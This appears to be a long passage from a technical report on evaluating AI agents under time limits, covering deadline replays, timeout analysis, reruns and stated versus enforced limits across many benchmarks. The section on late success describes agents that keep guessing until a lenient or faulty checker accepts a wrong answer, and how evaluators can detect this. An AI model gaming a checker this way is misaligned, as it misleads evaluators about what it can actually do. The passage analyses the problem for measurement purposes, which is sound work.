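In the paper's example, all answers are valid and half are on time. On-time answers gain 0.05 on average and late ones 0.35, so the overall average is 0.2 and the prediction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The delivered value is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The formula gives the difference between the prediction and the delivered value as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075.

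There is no error if every answer is on time or every answer is late. For a given gap in value between on-time and late answers, the error is largest when half the answers are on time. An evaluator who has recorded the value and arrival time of each answer can avoid the error by averaging the value over on-time answers only, then multiplying by their share of all answers.

*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) warns that setting a maximum share of late answers and then choosing the agent with the best answers can rank agents differently than ranking them by the quality they deliver on time. Suppose agent C gets 90 of 100 answers right, but 10 of those 90 arrive late. Agent D gets 85 right, all on time. An evaluator who tolerates 10% late answers would choose C, even though it delivers 80 right answers on time and D delivers 85.

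### What the replay found

To keep the answers fixed, the researchers gave Haiku 60 seconds for each of 1,200 new decisions and collected one answer per mode. They then applied shorter deadlines to the recorded arrival times. Every answer was valid, so π was 1. The table shows the results for a deadline of 2.1 seconds.

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| On-time share | 96% | 45% |
| Mean gain of all answers | 0.0501 | 0.1605 |
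| Mean gain of on-time answers | 0.0504 | 0.0509 |
| Mean gain of late answers | 0.0444 | 0.2511 |
| Predicted value (on-time share × mean gain of all answers) | 0.0482 | 0.0726 |
| Delivered value | 0.0485 | 0.0230 |

Thinking mode's late answers gained about five times as much as its on-time ones. The prediction was that thinking mode would lead by about 0.024 per decision, but it trailed by about 0.025.

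Part of this error came from mixing different kinds of decisions. When the researchers compared only answers with the same sample type, number of measurements and batch, the prediction for thinking mode fell to 0.0470, still twice the actual result. The product overstated thinking mode's advantage over fast mode by 0.0241 (95% confidence interval 0.0165 to 0.0317) in a test the researchers had fixed before collecting the data.

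The error was largest at a deadline longer than the shortest one. At 4 seconds it was 0.0531, because the answers that were still late gained 0.39 on average, while the on-time answers gained only 0.07. At 10 seconds almost every answer was on time and the error was close to zero.

The amount of thinking largely determined which answers were late.

| Thinking tokens | Answers | On time at 2.1 s | Share that accepted the sample | Mean gain |
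|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 96.7% | 9% | 0.049 |
| 1 to 150 | 206 | 10.2% | 1% | 0.015 |
| 151 to 400 | 306 | 0% | 29% | 0.278 |
| More than 400 | 148 | 0% | 63% | 0.526 |

When the model answered on time in thinking mode, it had therefore usually not thought at all. Longer thinking may not have caused the higher gains, since decisions that prompt more thought may also have more to gain. The closeness of the decisions does not fully explain the pattern, because among similarly close decisions, late answers still gained 0.194 more on average than on-time ones.

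### How far the result holds

A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed that the product overstated thinking mode's advantage, this time by 0.0191 (95% interval 0.0039 to 0.0341). Late answers again gained more than on-time ones, 0.206 against 0.066. But thinking mode now delivered 0.025 more than fast mode, with an interval that included zero, so the repeat did not confirm that fast mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

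The direction of the error depends on the default action. The researchers rescored the same answers as if the laboratory accepted a sample whenever an answer was late. Under this default, an answer adds value only by rejecting a bad sample. Haiku's rejections took a median of 2.0 seconds, compared with 4.6 for its acceptances. The product understated thinking mode's advantage at 4 and 6 seconds in both experiments, but their results conflicted at 2.1 seconds.

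For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the researchers did not detect a benefit from thinking or a change in that benefit with the deadline. Thinking reduced the average loss relative to the best possible decision from 0.062 to 0.047, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage grew by 0.015 between the 2.1-second and 60-second deadlines, with a 97.5% interval from −0.013 to 0.045. Effects of a few hundredths remain possible. Sonnet already made good decisions in fast mode and usually answered without thinking even in thinking mode, so thinking had little benefit for a short deadline to reduce.

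A further comparison tested four Claude models on 480 decisions, which included more difficult cases than the replay. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 on hard ones. Its answers were worth 0.454 on average, but by 2.1 seconds it had delivered only 0.047, compared with 0.284 for Sonnet in fast mode. From 4 seconds on, a paid faster version of Opus delivered the most.

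Even so, the product was almost exactly right for standard Opus at 2.1 seconds. It understated the value of Claude Fable 5.1, but also grouping decisions by difficulty removed the error. The researchers then used both methods to choose a model for various deadlines and sample values, and tested the choices on held-out decisions. The choice of method changed the result in only 4 of 42 cases, and none of those differences was clearly distinguishable from chance. The product can therefore misstate a model's value without leading a customer to choose the wrong model.

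### When the server is busy

The share of answers that arrive on time on an idle server may not hold in ordinary use. In one test, the small open model Qwen3-8B ran on one graphics processor and received either 8 or 56 requests at once. With 8 requests, 79.2% of answers in thinking mode were valid and met a 45-second deadline. With 56, only 1.4% did, or 1 answer in 72.

An operator looking only at total output would have seen an improvement, because the server went from 140 tokens per second to 438. But each thinking answer came at about half the speed, 17.4 tokens per second instead of 35.8. The longest answer that can meet a deadline has roughly

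speed × (deadline − time of the first token)

tokens. With 8 requests, the first token arrived after about 2 seconds, which left time for about 1,540 tokens. With 56, it arrived after about 10 seconds, which left time for about 610, while the median thinking answer was about 1,260 tokens long. Fast answers had only seven tokens, and all of them met the deadline under both loads.

This is a severe test, since real laboratories rarely send 56 requests at once. When the researchers simulated 56 laboratories working at their own pace with fast answers, the same processor had spare capacity. Haiku's median response time on Anthropic's servers did not rise when the researchers increased their own traffic tenfold. An evaluator planning to run a model on a shared machine should still measure the on-time share under the expected load.

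The harness can make answers late as well. In one experiment, the clock started when the measurement became available instead of when the harness sent the request. The harness spaced out its requests, which added a median of 4.6 seconds to the measured response time. At least 96.5% of answers in each mode then missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the results at that deadline could not be used to compare the models.

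### Separating slow answers from wrong ones

Many applications keep using the last answer until a new one arrives. A call center's software, for example, may keep recording while a customer reads out card details because the instruction to pause has not arrived. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) measures in-force accuracy, the share of time during which the decision in use is correct. Its eight simulated scenarios cover software debugging, an assembly station, support calls and voice control of presentations.

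They sort every wrong moment by its cause. A judgment error is an answer that was wrong for the situation the model saw, when the correct decision hasn't changed since. A stale error is an answer that was right for the situation the model saw but has since become wrong. A compound error is an answer that was wrong from the start, when the correct decision has also changed since. The table shows three models when the situation updates every two seconds.

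| Share of time | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | GPT-5.6-Terra, no reasoning | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision in use | 52.1% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| Stale error | 45.6% | 21.0% | 2.7% |
| Judgment error | 0.0% | 11.7% | 35.8% |
| Compound error | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| No decision yet | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| *Accuracy if time is ignored* | *99.9%* | *81.9%* | *62.4%* |
| *Median response time* | *2.35 s* | *1.36 s* | *0.23 s* |

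Astra and Jev have fairly similar scores, but Astra almost always answers correctly and would gain from responding faster, while Jev is fast enough and would gain from better judgment.

The losses combine in an exact formula:

A = O × U + λ.

A is the in-force accuracy, and O is the share of time during which the decision in use comes from a situation that still calls for the same decision. U is the model's accuracy during that time, and λ is the share of time during which an answer that was wrong for an earlier situation happens to be right for the current one. If a scenario of H seconds is divided into K stretches that each have one correct decision, and every answer takes L seconds, then O is 1 − K × L / H, provided each stretch is longer than L. With 20 stretches in two minutes and a delay of 1.5 seconds, O is 75%, so even a model that always answers correctly has an in-force accuracy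 of 75%.

In this benchmark, multiplying the two averages, accuracy without time pressure and O, gives a good estimate of each model's score. The estimates are 52.0% for Astra, 58.7% for Terra and 59.3% for Jev, all slightly below the real scores. Some models made more mistakes just after the correct decision had changed, when they were already losing time to slow responses. The losses from mistakes and slow responses then overlap, which probably explains part of the difference.

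The ranking depends on how fast the situation changes. Jev scored 56.7% and Astra 23.2% with updates every second, but Astra scored 87.5% and Jev 61.6% with updates every eight seconds. Lin and Wang calculated these scores from the same recorded answers and response times, which assumes that models respond just as fast when requests come more often.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, separated the effect of delay from the effect of worse decisions in a live shooting game. They trained a small program, not a language model, to imitate a scripted player. As a control, they made the script wait for the program's server before each move while still making its own decisions. The script's drop in performance when it waits is the effect of delay, and the remaining gap between the waiting script and the program is the effect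 of worse decisions.

On one computer, waiting reduced shooting accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points, and worse decisions reduced it by about as much. On a second computer, which almost never skipped a game update, the loss from waiting disappeared, but worse decisions still reduced accuracy by 5.6 points. A speed penalty can therefore come from the test machine instead of the model. In a conveyor-belt simulation with a 400-millisecond deadline, better decisions stopped helping once the delays exceeded the deadline.

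### The best balance varies by task

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in simulated stock trading and the fighting game Street Fighter. In trading, where faster agents got better prices, the largest model did best, with 14 billion parameters and a response time of 713 milliseconds. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered in 394 milliseconds lost money. In Street Fighter, a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in 195 milliseconds won.

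Being faster than that did not help in Street Fighter. The smallest model took 142 milliseconds and did worse, and the game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds. Kang and colleagues also sped up models by storing some layers with less numerical precision, which makes answers worse if too many layers are compressed. In trading, the 14-billion-parameter model did best with 20% of its layers compressed, earning a daily return of 26.5%. With 40% compressed, the return fell to 12.9%.

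These models are old, and the trading test covered two stocks on a single day, so the returns mean little. Each compression level was tested in 40 Street Fighter matches, and the best one won only three more than the uncompressed model. The large differences between model sizes are better evidence that the best trade-off for one task does not carry over to another.

A harness can query a fast and a slow model at once instead of always relying on one. In *Late but Valuable*, one policy used the thinking answer if it was on time and the fast answer otherwise. Averaged over five deadlines, it delivered 0.0077 more per decision than the better single mode, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone, and a live test was inconclusive. In StreamDecisionBench, the best combination paired a fast model from Perplexity with corrections from Astra. Averaged over update intervals from half a second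 to eight seconds, it scored 69.5%, versus 63.4% for the fast model alone.

The rule for combining answers matters as much as the models. With updates every second, Jev alone scored 56.7%. Adding corrections from Terra at low effort lowered the score to 49.4% when a late correction could replace Jev's answer to a newer situation, but left it at 56.7% when the harness ignored late corrections.

### From single decisions to long tasks

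The covariance formula also applies to whole runs, with T for finishing within the limit and v for success. But the error may have the opposite sign, because slow runs of coding agents often fail. For the agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs averaged 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Suppose half of an agent's runs finish within the limit and 60% of those succeed, while 40% of the slower runs would succeed if they could continue. The success rate without a limit is then 50%, so the product predicts 50% × 50% = 25% success under the limit, but the true rate is 50% × 60% = 30%.

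Task difficulty complicates this pattern. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but among different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. Hard tasks probably produce both long runs and failures, while on any one task the agents that take more steps to investigate and test may do better. The direction of the error can therefore change with the mix of tasks and agents. Both studies measured length in steps, which need not match elapsed time.

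Synthetic decisions are a weaker guide to per-step deadlines within a long task. Each decision in *Late but Valuable* is the last one about its sample, and the events in StreamDecisionBench are the same whatever the model answers. In a long task, a late decision changes the situations that follow, so the value of one answer depends on what the agent does afterwards. The evaluator therefore has to run the task with the deadline in force and score the outcome, because applying a shorter deadline to recorded answers would match them with situations the agent might never have reached.

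## Checking whether timed-out runs would have succeeded

A timeout shows only that an agent was still working when its time ran out. The agent may have been close to success or stuck repeating a command that could never work. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator can sort the failed runs by how they ended, grade whatever work the timed-out runs produced, and rerun the tasks with more time to find the limit beyond which the success rate stops rising much.

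### Sorting the failures

| How the run ended | What happened | What a longer limit could change |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | The model provider, the test machine or the harness failed | Unknown, so the run needs repeating |
| Timeout | The harness stopped the agent while it was working | Possibly the result |
| Wrong answer | The agent delivered a complete result, and the checker rejected it | Nothing |
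| Early exit | The agent stopped with part of the work undone | Nothing, unless the agent gave up because time was short |

Runs that ended in infrastructure errors should be excluded first, because they provide no information about the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that led to repairs in 28 of its 89 tasks and a new version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Before sorting the failures, the researchers removed the runs that had ended in provider interruptions, login errors, crashed test environments and similar problems, about 27% of all runs.

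Dropping that many runs can bias the result, because a long run has more time for something to break. If breakdowns occur at random, once every five hours on average, a one-hour run has an 82% chance of finishing without one, and a five-hour run only 37%. Repeating the affected runs restores the balance between long and short tasks, but within each task, slow runs are still underrepresented. Resuming the affected runs from a saved state would avoid both problems. Delays that slow a run without crashing it are harder to spot, because any timeouts they cause look like ordinary ones.

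More than half of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% with the Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Claude Code, but these harnesses ran different models, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

Answers marked wrong need a separate check, because the checker may be faulty. In five of the repaired tasks, the success rate rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the new checker accepted valid solutions that the old one had rejected. More time would not have helped those runs. Running a known-correct solution through the checker catches some of these faults, but the checker may still reject a different valid solution, so it is worth reading a sample of the rejected answers.

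### Grading what the agent left behind

The Terminal-Bench harness grades a timed-out run on the state the agent left the environment in, and 11.8% of the timeouts graded this way passed. The agents in those runs may have been checking finished work when time ran out. An evaluator who counts every timeout as a failure gives them no credit for it.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), stops runs after five hours and grades the files in the output folder. Only 3.8% of runs reached the limit, and these averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others.

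| Difficulty | Mean score of runs that ended in time | Mean score of timed-out runs | Share of runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (easiest) | 48.6 | 39.2 | 3.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 25.9 | 17.7 | 3.2% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 7.0 | 1.3 | 6.4% |

Runs on the hardest tasks timed out most often, which explains part of the gap in average score between timed-out runs and the others. But timed-out runs also scored 6 to 9 points lower within each difficulty level. The gap also varied by harness: timed-out runs scored almost as well as the others with Codex (35.1 against 36.8) but far lower with Claude Code (22.0 against 40.1).

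A run can make a lot of progress and still have a low score at the cutoff. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam have preconditions, and a run that misses one scores zero whatever else it achieved. One task asks for an orchestral score as a PDF, a MIDI file and a screenshot. An agent that exported the MIDI file but apparently not the other two got zero. A run that the harness stopped just before the agent saved its last file would also get zero.

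Even without reruns, these figures limit how much a longer cap could have helped. Let S be the success rate under the limit and U the share of runs that timed out without passing. The success rate with unlimited time, p, then satisfies

S ≤ p ≤ S + U,

because more time cannot rescue a run that the agent had already ended. The lower bound assumes that agents whose timed-out runs passed would not have gone on to spoil their work. If an agent succeeds in 40% of runs and another 5% time out without passing, unlimited time would give it at most 45%.

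By the same reasoning, the five-hour limit can't have had much effect on average scores in Agents' Last Exam. If every timed-out run had scored 100, the overall average would have risen by 3.8% of 79.3 points, or about 3 points. If those runs had done as well as the others, it would have risen by half a point. For OpenClaw, the harness with the most timeouts (5.7%), the average would have risen by at most 4.5 points.

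### When most runs reach the limit

The bound is not very informative if most runs time out. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software. Each task consists of subtasks, and a run's reward is a weighted average of its subtask scores, from 0 to 1. Only 6.4% of runs reached the reward of 0.95 needed to count as resolved.

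Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (79%) timed out, 124 (19%) ended because the agent stopped by itself, and 18 failed because of the harness. The total matches 15 of the 17 models, apparently all except Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, so this breakdown may leave out the two models with the highest average rewards.

The timed-out runs were mostly far from finished, with mean rewards from 0.10 to 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can take many correct actions in a row but can't reliably finish the work in time. This fairly describes what happened in 90 minutes, but it doesn't establish whether the agents were stuck. If reward grew at a steady rate, a run at 0.35 would need a little over four hours in total and a run at 0.10 would need 15. Progress is rarely steady, though. An agent may spend an hour understanding a problem before it completes any subtask, or it may complete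 the easy ones right away and then stall.

The averages also don't show that some runs came close to succeeding. Of all 782 runs, 90 had rewards between 0.75 and 0.95, almost twice the number that succeeded. The agents ended only 14 of these 90 runs themselves, so the time limit probably stopped many of the rest.

Those 14 agents stopped voluntarily, so more time would not have helped them. On one legal task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and rewards between 0.80 and 0.87. They had done most of the work and misjudged whether it was complete.

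An evaluator could learn more by saving a copy of the environment after 30, 60 and 90 minutes and grading the copies later. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would suggest that the agent was slow, while 0.3 at all three times would suggest that it was stuck. The agent should not see these grades, because it would learn from them which parts of its work are wrong.

Recorded running times are also worth checking. The model Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, almost twice the stated limit, yet resolved only one task. Either Hy3 had more time than the other models and gained little from it, or the recorded time includes something the limit doesn't count.

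### Rerunning with more time

The most direct test is to run the tasks again with a longer limit. *Benchmarks as Software* reports such a test for some of its agents, with limits up to 32 times the original, which would turn a 15-minute limit into eight hours. The agents could stop as soon as they finished, so most runs did not need the full time.

At the longest time limit, few runs timed out, except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models. GLM 5.1, running in Claude Code, reached high coverage (the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of several attempts) with much less time than the other agents. GPT-5.4 also reached high coverage but used more tokens. Gemma 4 31B and the Qwen 3.5 models solved more tasks as the limit grew, then leveled off at lower coverage. Lack of time no longer explains most of Gemma's unsolved tasks, but the plateau is less certain for the Qwen models because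 some of their runs were still timing out.

The extra time also narrowed the gap between harnesses. Under the normal limits, switching an OpenAI model from Codex to the simpler harness Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, according to the conference abstract of *Benchmarks as Software*. With limits 32 times as long, the gap shrank from about 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini, and a gap of about 20 points closed for GPT-5.4. In the formula S = p × F(γ), the two harnesses have almost the same p, but Terminus-2 has a lower F under the normal limits.

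The timeouts on Terminal-Bench therefore made agents look considerably less capable than they were. The same may not be true of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are much longer. Its designers also adjusted the tasks' difficulty by repeatedly running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a 90-minute limit, so a longer limit would make the benchmark easier than they intended.

Reruns can exaggerate the benefit of extra time if the evaluator repeats only the timed-out runs and starts them from scratch, because each then gets a second chance. Suppose 30 of 100 runs time out, and a fresh attempt at one of those tasks would succeed within the old limit 20% of the time. The reruns would add six successes that did not need the extra time. The evaluator can avoid this by resuming the stopped runs from a saved state, or by rerunning every task and counting as gains only the successes that come after the old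 limit.

### A floor and a sensitivity test

Terminal-Bench 2.1 advises against tuning each task's limit to a particular set of agents, because that would require repeated experiments and add another subjective choice. Instead, it raises limits that were too tight to at least about 1.5 times what a known-correct solution and the checker need. The rule covers memory and processors as well as time. For example, if the solution and the checker take 20 minutes to run, the time limit must be at least about 30 minutes.

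This factor of 1.5 has a different purpose from the one in Collab-Overcooked. The known-correct solution runs without any thinking or exploration, so the floor guarantees only that the task is feasible, and an agent may need far more time. The researchers therefore also recommend testing how much the results change when the time limit changes.

A practical way to do this is to keep doubling the limit until few runs still time out and another doubling adds no more successes than chance could. A flat success rate is not enough by itself, because the rate can rise later at longer limits, as in the retry model.

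### Concise, slow and looping agents

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of actions allowed instead of the time. In each of its 600 tasks, an agent receives conflicting reports from other agents, for instance about whether a software release is working. It has to find out which report is right and then repair the system. The reference solutions average about 10 actions, so the standard limit of 20 is about twice their length.

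| Model | Success with 20 actions | With 30 | With 40 | Runs that reached the limit of 20 | Runs that reached the limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

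The two Claude models rarely reached even the shortest limit, and most of their failures had other causes. Opus 5 still gained 1.8 points when the limit rose from 20 to 40 actions, but runs rescued by the longer limit can explain at most 0.5 points of that gain. Each limit had its own set of runs, and chance variation between the sets is large enough to explain the rest.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is capable but slow, exploring extensively before it changes anything. Its success rate more than doubled when the limit rose from 20 to 40 actions. With 60 actions it reached 30.7%, and only 3.3% of runs ended at the limit, so by the bound above, more actions could have added at most 3.3 points. It trailed Gemini 3.7 Flash by 7.5 points at 20 actions and led by 2 points at 40, though that lead could be due to chance. Once both success rates had leveled off, at 60 actions for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 40 for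 Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer model led by 3.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues describe Gemini 3.5 Flash as looping because it kept rereading files and repeating commands, but its success rate rose 10 points when the limit doubled from 20 actions to 40. For every 100 runs that reached the 20-action limit, doubling it added about 11 successes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with about 24 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash still reached the 40-action limit in 44% of its runs, so the data don't show where its success rate would level off.

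Cost per solved task is a poor way to tell the two apart. Between 20 and 40 actions, it fell from $4.44 to $3.50 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign of productive work. But in their data it fell even more for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from $39.54 to $8.69.

For a looping agent, changing a setting may work better than extending the limit. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.5% within 20 actions, slightly more than it scored at high effort within 40.

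The limit also complicates the benchmark's main ranking. GPT-6 Astra leads with 28.7%, but it was allowed 40 actions, while the other 14 models were allowed 20. With 40 actions, Claude Opus 5 scored 27.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.2%, both too close to Astra's score to rank the three models clearly.

### Late success and repeated guessing

The designers of Collab-Overcooked worried that a loose limit might inflate the success rate. This can happen if an agent keeps guessing until a faulty checker accepts a wrong answer. If the checker wrongly accepts each bad guess with probability f, and the guesses are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k guesses is

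1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, an agent that guesses ten times succeeds about 10% of the time, and one that guesses a hundred times succeeds about 63% of the time. A longer limit allows more guesses, so it raises the score of an agent that can't do the task.

The formula applies only if the agent learns whether each guess passed. On Terminal-Bench, the tests run once, after the agent has stopped. An agent that produces a hundred versions still submits only one, so extra time alone does not raise the chance that the checker wrongly accepts it. The risk returns if the agent can run tests that closely resemble the final ones. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench reduces this risk by giving the visible tests little weight and basing most of the reward on harder, hidden cases.

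Coverage has the same weakness even when the tests are hidden, because each attempt is graded separately. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, an agent that cannot do a task has a 23% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in five attempts. Evaluators should therefore be more careful with coverage than with the average success rate when they are unsure of the checker.

Faulty checkers also give undeserved credit under short limits. In the Terminal-Bench task overfull-hbox, a broken environment left the checker without information it needed, so it accepted outputs that the repaired version rejects. After the repair, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The right response is to fix the checker, since a shorter limit would also penalize legitimate slow runs.

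Trial and error can also be a legitimate way to succeed. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to help solve logic puzzles by choosing how to split each one into simpler parts. On 100 puzzles, it solved 46 in its first run and 53 in at least one of five runs. The best fixed rule solved 52 in its first run and 53 in at least one of five. The model gained more from repetition because its choices varied more from run to run. Its extra solutions are as valid as the first ones, but five runs of up to 30 minutes each use far more computing time than one.

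Whether late success counts as competence depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do in real use. A coding agent can run the tests twenty times and hand over only the version that works, but an agent that sends twenty emails until one is right has not done its job. The evaluator can account for this in the test by making harmful mistakes permanent, as Collab-Overcooked does when the cooks deliver the wrong dish.

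To check for guessing, an evaluator can regrade the successes that arrived after the old limit, along with a sample of earlier ones, using new test cases or human reviewers. If the late successes fail more often, part of the gain from the longer limit is not real. The evaluator can also read the logs to see whether an agent was slowly finding and fixing the cause of an error or guessing by submitting unrelated variations until something passed.

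The Terminal-Bench curves are weak evidence against widespread guessing. If agents could keep trying until a lenient checker accepted something, coverage would keep rising toward 100% as the limit grew, but for several models it leveled off well below that.

### Applying shorter limits to recorded runs

An evaluator with long runs on file can calculate the score under a shorter limit without running anything. This is exact only if the limit does not influence the agent's decisions. The probability of any particular sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ is the product of the probabilities of its steps,

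P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

If none of these factors depends on the limit, their product doesn't either. The first 20 minutes of a two-hour run then have the same distribution of actions, observations and delays as a run with a 20-minute limit. If the agent paces itself by a stated limit, the factors change and the calculation is only an approximation.

The puzzle-solving procedure used by Erata and colleagues has a limit of 30 minutes per puzzle. Within that time, a conventional solver works on each part of the puzzle for up to five seconds. If it fails, the language model chooses how to split that part further. The model's choice depends on the puzzle and not on the time left, so a recorded 30-minute run also shows what would have happened under a 10-minute limit. The effect of shortening the five-second limit is not as easy to work out from a recorded run.

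The five-second limit is different because shortening it can change the rest of the run. If the solver took four seconds on some part, a three-second limit would have made the model split that part instead, and the record does not show what would have followed. The same is true of an agent's time limits for single commands, because shortening them can change what the agent sees next.

*CheckerBench* applies time cutoffs to complete runs of coding agents. Averaged over all 21 combinations of model and harness, the success rate was 7.2% at 10 minutes of active time, 26.1% at 30, about 30% at 40 and 32.3% at 50. The rate was still rising at 50 minutes, but more slowly. The last 10 minutes added 2.25 points, and Qwen3.8-Max and HY4-Preview gained the most from them.

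In a sample of the failed runs, 25% had exhausted their budget. If the sample is typical, about 17% of all runs failed for this reason, and unlimited time could have raised the success rate to at most 49%. A simple extrapolation gives a much lower limit of about 35%. It assumes that each further gain would shrink by the same proportion as the last two, which fell from about 4.0 points to 2.25. The true value could be higher if some agents needed hours instead of minutes.

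Nobody has tested whether these agents would score the same if the harness imposed the shorter limits from the start. For a new benchmark, an evaluator can check this by running some of the tasks with the short limit in force and comparing the success rate with the one calculated from the long runs. If the two rates agree within the margin of error, the long runs can reasonably replace short-limit runs on the remaining tasks.

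The check also has to use the benchmark's grading rule. CheckerBench counts only finished runs, so work that was already good enough but not yet submitted is a failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode harness passed 39.7% of tasks under the benchmark's full rules, but 48.7% when the run didn't have to end normally and the agent didn't have to follow a sound process.

To calculate how a harness that grades unfinished work would have scored a run at each cutoff, the evaluator needs a copy of the environment saved at that point. The score can fall as well as rise with later cutoffs, because an agent may have a working solution after 20 minutes and then break it while trying to improve it. If this happens often, changing the time limit won't fix the problem, and the evaluator should report it separately from slowness.

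## Deciding whether to tell the agent its limit

An agent that knows its time limit may choose a simpler design, run fewer tests or submit early, so the limit can change the score even if no run reaches it. The evaluator therefore chooses both an enforced limit, at which the harness stops the run, and a stated limit, which the agent reads in its instructions. The two are usually the same, but an evaluator can also enforce a limit without stating it.

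### Six models at eight limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and forecasting storm surges. The tasks have time limits of 4 to 18 hours and no pass mark. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. The agent can submit several versions, and the last one counts. It has to decide for itself when further work isn't worthwhile.

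The researchers ran six models at eight time limits, doubling from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit. On an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is less than four minutes. The instructions always stated the limit. Each model made four attempts per task at the shorter limits and eight at the full limit. The table gives average scores at six of the eight limits, with the share of the limit that the agent used in parentheses. Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checks the time only between turns.

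| Limit | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1 (106%) | 6.7 (106%) | 2.9 (88%) | 2.3 (60%) | 1.1 (92%) | 0.4 (103%) |
| 1/16 | 21.1 (100%) | 17.7 (100%) | 14.3 (82%) | 9.5 (67%) | 4.1 (81%) | 3.3 (88%) |
| 1/8 | 27.6 (100%) | 26.6 (100%) | 22.1 (85%) | 14.4 (70%) | 6.6 (74%) | 5.0 (86%) |
| 1/4 | 32.3 (99%) | 32.1 (99%) | 34.1 (86%) | 21.4 (72%) | 8.7 (68%) | 6.4 (81%) |
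| 1/2 | 38.6 (98%) | 37.2 (98%) | 43.5 (87%) | 31.6 (75%) | 9.6 (60%) | 9.2 (80%) |
| Full | 44.2 (95%) | 41.2 (95%) | 54.6 (86%) | 41.6 (75%) | 12.4 (56%) | 11.8 (74%) |

The two GPT models used almost all of the time allowed, whatever the limit. Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of it and Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%, even though the longest limit was 128 times the shortest.

Astra was 5 to 7 points ahead of Fable 5.2 with an eighth of the time or less. The two were about level with a quarter of the time, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points with all of it. A benchmark with the same tasks and an eighth of the time would therefore have ranked Astra first.

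Counting timeouts would badly understate how much Opus gains from more time. None of its runs timed out at a quarter of the full limit, so the bound S ≤ p ≤ S + U implies that more time would not have helped. Yet its score almost doubled by the full limit. The bound assumes that an agent that stops by itself would have stopped at the same point under a longer limit, but Opus's stopping point changes with the limit.

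Stopping early only partly explains why Opus trailed the GPT models at shorter limits. At half the limit, Opus scored 31.6 after working for about 37% of the full time, while Sol scored 32.1 after only about 25%. Cole and colleagues found that the GPT models more often run commands in the background and keep working in the meantime. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

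### The effect of the stated limit alone

In these runs the stated and enforced limits changed together, so a short limit could have lowered scores either because the agent was told about it or because it was enforced. To isolate the effect of the stated limit, the researchers compared limits of four and eight hours, neither of which any Opus 5.5 run reached. Telling Opus it had eight hours instead of four raised its average score by 14.3 points on aircraft design (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7) and by 7.1 points on storm-surge forecasting (3.6 to 10.5).

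Most runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours (38 of 48 on aircraft design and 40 of 48 on storm surges). The longer runs are unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores between the two limits. On aircraft design, the ten longer runs would have needed to average about 95 to explain it, while runs with a four-hour limit averaged about 27.

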